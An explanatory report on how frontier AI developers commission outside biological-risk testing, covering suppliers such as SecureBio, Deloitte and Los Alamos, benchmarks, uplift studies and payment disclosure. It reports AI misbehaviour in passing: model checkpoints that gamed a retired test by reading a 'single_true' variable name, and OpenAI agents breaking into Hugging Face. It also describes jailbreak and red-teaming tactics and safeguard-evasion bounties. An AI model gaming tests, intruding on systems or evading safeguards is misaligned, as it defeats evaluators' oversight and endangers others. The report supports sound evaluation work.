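# Biological risk testing bought by frontier AI developers: suppliers, prices, contracts and control over publication

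## What developers buy and why they buy it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Several of them pay outside organisations and individual scientists to help test whether a model could assist someone in making a biological weapon. The work includes writing virology exam questions, running laboratory trials with novices, and testing an unreleased model for a few weeks and reporting on it. The developer considers the results alongside those of its own tests when deciding whether to release the model and how strict its safeguards should be.

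Developers can't simply remove biological knowledge from their models. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity on the company's models, pointed out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. Developers therefore have to ask how much a model adds to the risk, and describing how they measure that requires some specialist terms.

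### The terms

Uplift is the extra success a person has at a harmful task when using a model, compared with using only other resources such as the internet. To take a harmless example, suppose forty people who have never baked try to make a sourdough loaf, twenty using the internet and twenty using the internet and a chatbot. If eight people in the first group and twelve in the second produce an edible loaf, the uplift is 20 percentage points. An experiment like this is called an uplift study. The comparison matters because a model can contain a lot of knowledge and still add little to what a search engine offers. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues wrote in February 2026, in a passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, that models were doing increasingly well on biology tests but that it "remains unclear whether they uplift novice users".

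Most of those biology tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Testers run the same benchmark on many models to compare them. A baking benchmark, for example, might have a hundred questions such as "The crust is pale and the crumb is gummy; what went wrong?" The test is easy to repeat because nobody has to bake anything, but it doesn't show what a beginner could bake with the answers.

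In red-teaming, experts probe a model or its safeguards as a hostile user might. Safeguards stop a deployed model from giving dangerous help. They consist of refusals that developers train into the model and filters that screen its inputs and outputs. For example, a red-teamer testing a bakery chatbot instructed to keep a recipe secret might pose as a new employee or ask for the recipe one ingredient at a time.

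When a model refuses a question, testers can't tell whether it knows the answer. Developers therefore also make helpful-only versions of their models, which answer any request. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risk, calls these models "railfree".

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own safety policy requires stronger safeguards. It is set in advance so that nobody has to argue about whether the safeguards are needed when a model reaches the threshold.

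The developer then reports its tests and its release decision in a system card. Most frontier developers publish such a report, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cards can change after publication. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and on 30 October lowered one of SecureBio's scores in it from 61.6% to 59.2%. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reported that Astra had web search during that test and the models it was compared with did not.

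### What is on sale

In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI sorted its outside assessments into three kinds: independent evaluations, reviews of method, and probing by subject-matter experts. OpenAI offers to pay for all three, but some assessors decline payment.

In an independent evaluation, an outside team tests a model with its own methods and reaches its own judgement. An independent evaluation done before public release is a pre-release assessment, and the team usually works on a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during development. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes one that SecureBio carried out in 2026. SecureBio ran four benchmarks of biological knowledge and gave the model longer computational tasks to plan and carry out alone. Its own virologists and bioinformaticians also questioned the model freely. OpenAI had switched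 off its biology filters for these tests.

In a review of methods, the developer runs the tests and an outsider checks how they were done. OpenAI bought one in 2025 for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and alter. To find out how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it for harm, OpenAI's own staff did the retraining. Outside reviewers spent several weeks reading the results and recommending changes, and OpenAI recorded which changes it adopted and why it rejected the rest. OpenAI said it did not ask outsiders to run the experiment because few organisations beyond the big laboratories have the infrastructure. That is probably true, but the reviewers were still judging evidence the buyer had produced.

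For expert probing of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited a panel of specialists to try biological scenarios of their own, from start to finish, on a helpful-only model. The specialists then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. No novices took part, so the novice scores are the specialists' informed guesses.

OpenAI's post separates expert probing from red-teaming, which stress-tests particular safeguards. The company has since used the terms more loosely. The GPT-6.2 system card, quoted at length in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), uses "red-teaming" for an exercise in which two pandemic scientists tried to get unpublished threat information from a railfree model. Such a model has no safeguards to defeat, so by the 2025 definitions the exercise was expert probing. Readers comparing cards across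 years should check what the experts did before trusting the label.

The three kinds all have an outsider assessing something. Developers also pay for experiments, and for the ingredients of tests that they run themselves:

- Uplift studies. For biology the most demanding version takes place in a working ("wet") laboratory. OpenAI leans on benchmarks for its biological ratings, but both the Astra card and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) carry the caveat that further wet-lab uplift studies "may ultimately change this conclusion".
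- Benchmark licences. The developer gets the right to use a question set that someone else wrote, or commissions a new one, and runs it in-house. Secrecy is much of the value here: once questions circulate online, a model may have met them in training.
- Grading. Open-ended answers need a judge who has done the work at the bench. Related jobs include sitting the test to provide a human yardstick, and advising on what score should count as alarming.
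- Data for safeguards. Filters and refusals need examples of what to block and what to let through, sorted by people who can tell the difference. BioTIER, which SecureBio (2026), in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, describes, shows what such material looks like, though its use is to test safeguards. It has 542 prompts by PhD-level specialists in three tiers: topics to restrict, topics for verified researchers only, and ordinary biology that everyone should be able to ask about.

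Nobody sells a single test of the whole danger. An attacker would have to obtain materials, build and test an agent, turn it into a weapon and release it, and a model might help with some of these steps and not others. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, said in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that testing the whole process is very hard, so evaluators rely on "snapshots" instead. Each product on the list tests part of the process or is a tool for doing so.

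### Why they buy

Much of the demand comes from thresholds that developers set for their own models. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two that matter for biology. A model is "High" if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It is "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without a human. Anthropic has its own threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, which it revised in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). OpenAI has since added safety reviews. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass one before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers.

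No one can directly measure whether a model gives "meaningful help", so someone has to translate the phrase into tasks. That requires knowing where beginners go wrong in a virology laboratory, and AI companies mostly hire for other skills. They also can't easily write exam questions that their own model has never seen, whereas an academic with unpublished results can supply them.

The third motive is credibility. A company that grades a product it sells has a conflict of interest, and OpenAI's post on external testing lists protection against "self-confirmation" among the benefits of outside assessors. How much credibility a developer gains depends on what the assessor is free to publish.

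The industry has its own account of all this. The Frontier Model Forum is a body whose members are frontier developers, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives outside assessment three functions:

- Confirmation means checking the developer's own work, by repeating key tests, reviewing the methods, or following the argument from the evidence to the conclusion that a model is safe.
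- Robustness means coming at the same safety claim with different methods, which the assessor chooses, or attacking the safeguards directly.
- Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or hands that it lacks. The Forum notes that this spares companies from "maintaining large standing teams across every possible risk domain".

Most of the products fit somewhere in this scheme. A review of methods is confirmation, a pre-release assessment is mainly robustness, and question sets and grading are supplementation. The scheme reflects the buyers' view, because the Forum describes practices that its members use or have considered. In its account, developers choose when to bring in assessors and how much access to give them, and should share only "the minimum information necessary". Outside work complements internal processes rather than replacing them. The Forum wants assessors to be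 independent in judgement, but it leaves sustainable funding and rules for sharing findings, which a member of the public would probably put first, to a closing list of things still to develop.

### From GPT-4 to a regular series

OpenAI dates its outside testing to the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023, when it first let independent evaluators work on early checkpoints. A dangerous result was mostly hypothetical until July 2025, when OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT Agent as High in biology because the model might "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", as quoted in Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025). OpenAI made the same decision for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

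By 2026 the testing had become fairly regular, and SecureBio tested four OpenAI models in under eight months. It had two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for a week in early April, then tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives 26 October as the first day of access to that model, 22 days before its release. The Irish Times reported in September that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all stepping up biological risk testing, which may have included buying more of it. They were responding partly to events outside biology. Anthropic's Mythos model had raised alarm about hacking, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

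### How a threshold becomes an order: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had to place Astra below High, at High, or at Critical. For the High decision, it hypothesised that the main obstacle for novices is hands-on laboratory skill, especially the kind nobody writes down. It therefore needed questions about failed experiments, and practising scientists to write and answer them. For the Critical decision, it considered a different obstacle, the design of new biological agents, and needed experimental results that no model could have looked up.

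The table lists the eight tests and the scores OpenAI set as warning levels. The bracketed figures for High show the score if every refusal counts as a correct answer. For Critical, they show the score of a helpful-only version of the model.

| Test | What came from outside | Warning level | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | | | |
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | SecureBio's questions; scores of 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% (63.1%) |
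| Errors in published protocols, 108 questions | FutureHouse's question set, which OpenAI adapted; scores of 19 PhD scientists | 54% | 41.4% (45.4%) |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge, 60 questions | Written with Gryphon Scientific | 80% | 63.3% (90.0%) |
| Errors in unpublished protocols, 156 questions | PhD scientists' own protocols; scores of 12 others | 36.4% | 48.4% (63.5%) |
| **Critical** | | | |
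| Packaging of a viral vector | Test by Dyno Therapeutics | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Effect of mutations on a human protein | Unpublished data from Velocity Bio | 0.60 | 0.40 (0.35) |
| Cell entry by bat coronaviruses | Unpublished data from an academic collaborator | 0.75 | 0.42 (0.45) |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria | Unpublished experimental data | 9.40 (lower is better) | 13.13 (12.58) |

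Astra passed the warning level on three of the four High tests and on none of the Critical ones, so as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High. Outsiders contributed to every row of the table. They also helped set the warning levels for the last three tests, a task OpenAI called "difficult" and for which it relied partly on a survey of 14 external experts. The biology chapter of the card does not state which of these contributors OpenAI paid, or how much.

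SecureBio separately assessed pre-release and helpful-only checkpoints of Astra using its own methods. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the benchmark behind the first row, it measured 57.8%, excluding the questions Astra refused. OpenAI's score was 55.8% with refusals counted as failures and 63.1% with refusals counted as successes. All three scores are far above the mark. On the Gryphon questions, the result depends on how refusals are counted. Astra scores 63.3% if they count as failures, which is below the warning level, and 90.0% if they count as successes, which is above it.

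Developers place such orders repeatedly because tests stop being useful. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four High tests, on which models may already score as high as the tests allow. It has already retired two older Critical tests. In one of those, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some checkpoints inferred that only one would, from a variable name in the test software that included "single_true".

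## Who gets paid

Developers name many of their biological suppliers in system cards but seldom say which ones they pay. Some suppliers describe their customers on their own websites. The best source for comparing companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute grades AI companies on safety twice a year, partly from a questionnaire. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered the latest questionnaire.

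The institute asked each company which "independent" organisations had tested its model, and defined independent as having no financial or governance ties to the company. Google DeepMind named three testers but said that it pays its testers. OpenAI included SecureBio in its answer, but listed only two government institutes and the nonprofit METR as having no financial ties to it. A company may therefore be paying a tester it calls independent. However, a tester named in a system card was not necessarily paid, because some of OpenAI's assessors decline payment.

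### SecureBio

SecureBio has the widest reach of any named supplier. *2025 in Review*, by its executive director and its director of AI (Mueller and Donoughe 2026), reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all cited SecureBio's tests in system cards or risk policies. It also reports that SecureBio's AI team tripled in size in 2025.

The best known of these tests is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio described in a published paper. SecureBio also has three private benchmarks, each covering a different area of biology relevant to misuse: World Class Bio, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Two other tests assess agents, which are models that use software and carry out several steps on their own. ABC-Bench tests computer-based design and laboratory work, and agents are getting better at its tasks. ABLE requires an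 agent to use specialised protein-design programs over a long computational workflow. According to Mueller and Donoughe, agents can operate the programs but apply their knowledge inconsistently from one step to the next.

SecureBio licenses its tests to "multiple frontier labs", which Mueller and Donoughe call a step towards "a more durable model". A licence can bring in money each time a developer has a new model to test, whereas a one-off study pays once. Mueller and Donoughe don't name the licensees, and a citation in a system card doesn't show that a developer is one. For example, xAI reported a text-only version of the Virology Capabilities Test for its Grok 4.1 model, but whether it paid for the questions isn't public.

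SecureBio also supplies material for pretraining data filtering, in which developers limit what a model learns by removing some text from its training data before training starts. Developers need a list of topics to remove and, as with the filters on a deployed model, sorted examples. SecureBio delivered lists of dangerous biological topics and training datasets, which it says fed directly into the design of several frontier models. It doesn't name the models.

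Filtering is appealing because a clever prompt can sometimes get round a model's refusal but can't make it reveal something it never learned. Mueller and Donoughe write that filtering reduces a model's capacity for catastrophic misuse and preserves its beneficial abilities, but they give no figures for either effect. A user could paste a missing paper into the conversation, so filtering probably works best against people who don't know which paper they need.

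SecureBio supplies both the topic list for the filter and the test questions, which creates a hypothetical risk. If the two overlap heavily, filtering could lower a model's score on SecureBio's tests more than it reduces the model's usefulness to an attacker, who might ask about topics that neither covers. A developer could reduce this risk by commissioning the test from someone who had no part in the filter.

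The rest of SecureBio's work for developers is services. It recruits specialists to provide human scores, checks the quality of evaluations, and carries out pre-release assessments, including the four for OpenAI in 2026. It has also studied how users get round biological safeguards. Outside the industry, it has a contract with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, and takes part in another with the EU's AI Office.

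OpenAI very likely pays SecureBio, although it hasn't said so directly. It told the Future of Life Institute that the two have no governance ties, but left SecureBio off its lists of testers with no financial ties and testers with no material commercial dependency. OpenAI doesn't regard free use of its models as a financial incentive, so it probably left SecureBio off because of fees or licences.

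### Consultancies and specialist firms

Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy in biological safety and security, worked with OpenAI on the questions about unwritten laboratory knowledge. OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages, and the questions cover all of them. Deloitte, the accounting and consulting group, took over Gryphon's staff in 2024. OpenAI was still using the questions under Gryphon's name in 2026.

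Deloitte has worked for at least two developers. A 2025 grading sheet from the Future of Life Institute lists it as the grader of an Anthropic uplift study, in which participants spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a bioweapon. Deloitte's staff marked the plans against a detailed rubric based on the steps needed to acquire the weapon. In the 2026 survey, Meta said that Deloitte, SecureBio, Frontier Design and the British AI company Faculty AI had helped with the biological side of its Muse Spark model.

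Meta said the four firms helped with threat modelling (working out how an attack might proceed and where a model could assist), designing experiments and tests, and interpreting the results. This is closer to consulting than to independent evaluation, although Meta listed it as external testing. Meta didn't say which firm did what, or whether it has financial ties to any of them.

Signature Science, an American scientific contractor, worked with SecureBio and Deloitte on Anthropic's long-form virology tasks, which test whether a model can plan complicated virology work from start to finish. Many specialist firms in this market are much less visible than SecureBio, and readers usually learn of them from one line in a customer's document.

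Some biotechnology companies can help with testing because their ordinary research produces relevant data. Dyno Therapeutics designs the harmless viruses that carry gene therapies into cells, so it has experimental data on how changes to a virus affect its behaviour. Besides the test that OpenAI used on Astra, Dyno helped with a similar one for Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. Anthropic called the arrangement a partnership, which may or may not have involved payment.

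Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, helped OpenAI build a way of testing models in a working laboratory. According to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025), GPT-5 suggested changes to a standard protocol for copying DNA, human scientists carried them out, and the model used the results to suggest more changes. The final protocol was 79 times as efficient as the original. OpenAI presented this mainly as scientific progress, but the same ability could also be useful to someone who wants to cause harm. Neither Axios nor OpenAI gives the financial terms.

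Google DeepMind says that it pays outside testers. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and said their work covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well as hacking, manipulation and loss of control. It didn't say who tested what. Apollo's work for OpenAI and Meta concerned deception by models, and Dreadnode specialises in hacking, so Vaultis is the most likely of the three to have tested biology, though this is a guess. Google DeepMind's wording suggests that it used other testers too.

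Developers can also pay collectively. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised trial of how much models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, help novices in a real laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, coordinated the trial and paid part of the cost. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* probably reports the same trial. In that paper, 153 participants used either the internet alone or the internet plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

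### Los Alamos and OpenAI

In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, announced a study of whether a model could help people do hands-on laboratory work. A White House executive order had directed the department's laboratories to help evaluate frontier models, including their biological capabilities.

OpenAI (2024) planned to give GPT-4o to experts and novices, who could speak to it and show it their equipment through a camera. Participants would do routine tasks such as inserting foreign genetic material into an organism, growing cells, and separating cells in a centrifuge. These harmless tasks were proxies for more complex ones that could be misused.

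The published study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), was a smaller pilot with ten laboratory employees who had never done bench work. Each had to insert a gene into *E. coli* bacteria, make the bacteria produce proinsulin, and prepare a sample for chemical analysis. Five used only the internet, and five also used OpenAI's o1 model. The paper contains no results for experts.

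On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the o1 group finished. After a second attempt, the totals rose to three and four. The chemical analysis then found proinsulin in samples from two people in the internet group and three in the o1 group. Even the wider gap on the first attempt is weak evidence of a difference, because a gap of two or more people would occur about half the time if four successes were split at random between two groups of five. Experts had also helped participants who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap.

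Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small for statistically significant results and give more weight to their observations. In early runs with voice and video, the model kept telling participants to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Participants found the voice and camera distracting and mostly used written instructions instead, so the researchers used o1 with text for the final version. Some participants still lost time reading its long answers.

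OpenAI described the collaboration more confidently. Its *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), published eleven months before the paper, called the work "successful" and said that it had assessed the risk of advanced models helping to create bioweapons. The announcement was mainly about an agreement to run OpenAI's models on a Los Alamos supercomputer for scientists at three national laboratories. Los Alamos was therefore becoming a large user of OpenAI's products while its staff were studying the risks of those products.

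OpenAI doesn't seem to have paid for the study. Los Alamos National Laboratory funded it from its own research programme, according to both the paper and the laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), so American taxpayers bore most of the cost. OpenAI contributed access to the models and technical advice.

A weapons laboratory can, in principle, run tests that SecureBio can't. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) pointed to the Department of Energy's "unique data, leadership computing and workforce". The data probably matter most for biological risk, because staff with security clearances can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge of weapons and judge whether the model has worked out something secret. A nonprofit without clearances has to rely on published research and its own experts' experience.

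The pilot didn't need any of this. It used harmless bacteria and common laboratory supplies, and Active Site ran a much larger bench trial without a weapons laboratory's help. A test that used classified knowledge would probably stay classified, so outsiders can't tell whether Los Alamos has run one for OpenAI.

### Hired participants and individual experts

An uplift study needs people who don't already know how to do the task, and developers can hire them through companies that recruit workers for AI projects. Anthropic hired the participants in its 2025 bioweapons study through two such companies, SepalAI and Mercor. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic says that it also engages workers through "data work platforms" to compare answers, evaluate safety and attack its models. It says it uses only platforms committed to fair pay.

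Experts are harder to trace because developers often report only how many they used. Nine biologists and two chemists red-teamed Claude Opus 4.7 for Anthropic, which didn't name them in the system card. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI wrote that it had paid private consultants "in some instances" for work related to its o3 model, and that the payment didn't depend on their findings.

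OpenAI and Anthropic also pay outsiders who break their biological safeguards. These bug bounties reward a universal jailbreak, a single prompting method that defeats the safeguards across many questions. Anthropic runs its programme privately through the platform HackerOne. OpenAI selects participants from applicants, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. Most participants presumably earn nothing, so the developer gets a lot of red-teaming but pays only for the successful attempts.

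### The record so far

In the table, "paid" means that the developer or supplier disclosed a payment, a contract or a prize. "Unpaid" means that the supplier said it covered the cost itself. Everything else is "not stated", even where payment is likely.

| Developer | Supplier | Service | Year | Payment | Known from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SecureBio | Pre-release assessments, virology questions | 2026 | Not stated; OpenAI omits it from the testers without financial ties | Both parties' reports; Future of Life Institute |
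| OpenAI | Gryphon Scientific | Questions on unwritten laboratory knowledge | Still in use in 2026 | Not stated | System cards |
| OpenAI | Los Alamos | Bench study with novices | 2024–25 | Unpaid | Romero-Severson and colleagues |
| OpenAI | Red Queen Bio | Method for laboratory testing | 2025 | Not stated | Axios |
| OpenAI | Private consultants | Work connected with o3; subject not given | 2025 | Paid in some instances | Future of Life Institute |
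| OpenAI, Anthropic | Bounty hunters | Attacks on biological safeguards | 2026 | Paid on success | Future of Life Institute |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Dyno Therapeutics | Tests of biological design | 2026 | Not stated | System cards |
| Anthropic | SepalAI, Mercor | Participants for an uplift study | 2025 | Paid (contracted) | Future of Life Institute |
| Anthropic | Deloitte | Grading of the same study | 2025 | Not stated | Future of Life Institute |
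| Anthropic | Eleven unnamed experts | Red-teaming | 2026 | Not stated | System card |
| Google DeepMind | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Outside testing; biological tester not identified | 2026 | Paid | Future of Life Institute |
| Meta | Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio, Frontier Design | Threat modelling, test design, interpretation | 2026 | Not stated | Future of Life Institute |
| Several, through the Frontier Model Forum | Panoplia Laboratories | Bench trial with novices | 2025 | Paid (co-funded) | Future of Life Institute |
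| Several, unnamed | SecureBio | Benchmark licences | 2025 | Paid | Mueller and Donoughe |
| Several, unnamed | SecureBio | Topic lists and datasets for filtering | 2025 | Not stated | Mueller and Donoughe |

The only supplier known to have worked unpaid is a public laboratory. The largest group is work for which payment or non-payment is not stated, including all work for Meta.

### Developers that name nobody

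xAI has disclosed the least of the five American developers. In the 2025 survey, neither xAI nor Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) named an outside tester. One replied that it intended to share its model with certain organisations but "we prefer not to disclose their identities", and the other that it had commissioned no such testing. As the institute laid out the answers, the refusal to give names belongs to Zhipu AI and the flat "no" to xAI.

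A year later xAI didn't answer the survey, so the institute checked the system card for Grok 4.1 and found no outside testers specified. xAI runs a public bug bounty, but it excludes model behaviour and AI safety, so someone who got Grok to help with a pathogen couldn't claim a reward. Z.ai answered in 2026 that it had commissioned no outside testing. The institute found no public mention of DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral commissioning any.

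The table includes testers named by Google DeepMind and Meta, but Google DeepMind named its testers only when the institute asked. It had told the public that outside evaluators tested Gemini 3.1 Pro for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, without identifying them. OpenAI and Anthropic name some organisations, but OpenAI hasn't identified the academic behind its bat coronavirus data, and Anthropic refers to "external red-teaming partners" without listing them.

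There can be good reasons to keep a supplier's name secret. A scientist who knows how to make a dangerous virus may not want strangers to know that an AI company pays for that knowledge. This reason is much weaker for a company that markets itself publicly. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the supplier's expertise or finding out whether it works for the developer's rivals.

New state laws only slightly improve disclosure of who gets paid. California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in assessing catastrophic risk, and New York and Illinois have similar provisions. A developer could probably comply without naming the evaluators or revealing what it paid them.

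### How concentrated supply is

The table lists more than a dozen organisations, but they don't all do the same job, so a developer can choose from only some of them for each. SepalAI can't replace SecureBio, and a company with one useful dataset can't assess an unreleased model.

AI developers name very few outside suppliers of biological capability testing. In the 2026 survey, OpenAI named SecureBio and CAISI as its biological testers for GPT-5.5. CAISI is part of the US government, so SecureBio is the only private supplier named. Google DeepMind didn't identify its biological tester, and Meta's four suppliers had a broader advisory role. Anthropic named one outside tester for Claude Opus 4.7, the British government's AI Security Institute, which tested hacking and alignment but not biology.

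Developers often use the same test questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all used the Virology Capabilities Test, or questions from it, on the models that the Future of Life Institute reviewed. This makes their scores easier to compare, but any weakness in the test affects all four companies' evidence. If the questions leaked into training data, all four would lose a useful measure at once, and virologists would need months to write and check a new test.

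Deloitte is the other supplier with several of the big customers. Its current and former staff, along with the question set it inherited from Gryphon, have contributed to tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Firms that can run laboratory trials may be even scarcer, because developers rarely order such trials. Anthropic ran no human uplift study for Claude Opus 4.7, and the institute found no mention of a randomised one from OpenAI after the GPT-5 system card. With so few orders, a firm would struggle to keep a laboratory and a recruitment team ready.

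Market shares can't be calculated from these figures, because the suppliers and developers haven't published what each contract is worth. One long licence could bring SecureBio more than all the expert panels in the table combined, or much less. New suppliers could enter the market, and universities have plenty of virologists, but only the developer can grant access to an unreleased model with its refusals removed. This gives developers considerable influence over how many competent suppliers there are.

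## How an uplift study is commissioned and run

Whoever commissions an uplift study must decide which type of attacker to study, what task will stand in for the attack, who takes part, what the control group may use, which version of the model the other group gets, who grades the work, how to analyse the grades, and how to act on the results. Developers outsource some of these steps to suppliers and do the rest themselves.

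Anthropic commissioned the best-documented recent uplift study in 2025 to help it decide how to release Claude Opus 4. That July, the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers, and Anthropic was the only one of them to report a human trial of this kind. OpenAI had worked with Gryphon Scientific on an earlier study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Active Site ran a third, a laboratory trial with 153 novices, which *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes in full. The table shows who was in charge at each step.

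| Step | Anthropic's trial | OpenAI and Gryphon | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Anthropic | OpenAI | Active Site, after consulting funders and advisers |
| Task | Author not named | Gryphon | Active Site |
| Participants | SepalAI and Mercor, under contract | Recruiter not named; Gryphon trained them | Active Site |
| Control group | Anthropic | OpenAI and Gryphon | Active Site |
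| Model access | Anthropic | OpenAI | Active Site, with models from three developers |
| Grading | Deloitte | Gryphon | Study staff who didn't know the groups |
| Analysis | Anthropic | OpenAI | Active Site and co-authors |
| Decision | Anthropic | None attached | None attached |

### Choosing the threat and the task

The threat scenario usually comes from the developer's safety policy. Anthropic asked whether Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon. A model that can do this needs the safeguards Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

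Nobody can directly test whether a model would help someone carry out a biological attack, so a study has to use a stand-in task. In Anthropic's trial, participants wrote a plan for acquiring a bioweapon but did no lab work. A written task is quick and fairly safe to run, but it leaves out the problems that arise in the lab. Anthropic acknowledged that text-based trials are much weaker proxies for real attacks, which also depend on materials, hands-on skill and persistence.

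OpenAI also used written tasks, but had Gryphon's specialists write them, one for each of OpenAI's five stages of threat creation. Each task covered a different process and agent, so a participant who answered all five perfectly would still not have learned how to make any one weapon.

Active Site had participants attempt five harmless tasks in a laboratory, starting with using a pipette accurately and moving on to growing cells and producing a harmless virus. Together these approximate the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The team left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do, and participants never had to combine the steps into one project.

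### The participants and the control group

The participants from SepalAI and Mercor worked in groups of eight to ten, with up to two days each. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others had the internet and a Claude model. Anthropic didn't specify in its account of the trial whether it assigned people to groups at random. With groups this small, a couple of unusually capable people in one group could produce much of the difference between groups.

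OpenAI's recruitment was stricter, because the tasks concerned real threats. All 100 participants were US citizens or permanent residents, passed a criminal background check and signed a non-disclosure agreement. Half had PhDs in biology and professional laboratory experience, and the other half had taken at least one university biology course. Within each half, OpenAI randomly assigned participants to use the internet alone or the internet plus GPT-4, which made four groups of 25. It had wanted ordinary students, but those who enrolled were older and better educated than it expected, with a median age of 25.

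Active Site advertised around Boston for adults with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and paid them by the hour. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI models.

Keeping a control group away from AI has become difficult because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. If control participants read those answers, the measured uplift shrinks. Active Site blocked chatbots and AI search summaries on the study's laptops and network. Even so, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI tools. Leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. OpenAI threatened to disqualify anyone who used another chatbot, and a proctor watched the experts' screens. Anthropic doesn't describe its precautions.

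### Which model they get

Only the developer can remove a model's refusals, so a supplier can't take over this step. Anthropic gave its participants Claude with the safeguards off, along with a longer reasoning mode and research tools.

In OpenAI's study, only the experts, who made up half of the participants, used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions. They worked under supervision at a secure site, without their phones. The students used the public version. About 10% of the students' conversations with the model contained a refusal, against about 1% of the experts', and OpenAI noticed students spending time trying to get round the safeguards. GPT-4 helped the experts more than the students, but the study can't show how much of that difference came from their expertise and how much from using a model that refused less often.

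In Active Site's trial, participants could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Some trained refusals probably remained, since Hong and colleagues don't describe the models as helpful-only.

### Marking the work

Deloitte marked the plans in Anthropic's trial. It had updated its rubric since the previous round, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the older model's score also needed recalculating. The rubric was one of the few ways the supplier had real influence over the result, because it determines which mistakes lose the most marks.

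An examiner who knows which plans had a chatbot's help may mark them differently without meaning to. Gryphon's examiners for OpenAI worked blind. One expert marked each answer, a second confirmed the mark, and a model checked it again. Anthropic's account doesn't say whether Deloitte's staff worked blind.

Even with blinding, written answers may not accurately measure what people know. OpenAI noticed that people using GPT-4 wrote longer answers with more relevant details, and wondered whether they knew more or had just written more down. People searching the web often don't record everything they find. A rubric that gives points for each step included could therefore give chatbot users higher scores even if they had learned no more.

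Active Site assessed results mostly with instruments, which leave less room for favoritism than human judgment. Two couriers who had no other part in the assessment collected the samples from both groups and shuffled them together, and staff then measured them without knowing whose they were.

### What groups of eight to ten can settle

In Anthropic's trial, the control group scored an average of 25% ± 13%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%. Anthropic expressed uplift as a ratio to the control group's score, which was 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. The older Sonnet 3.7 had an uplift of 1.53× under the new rubric.

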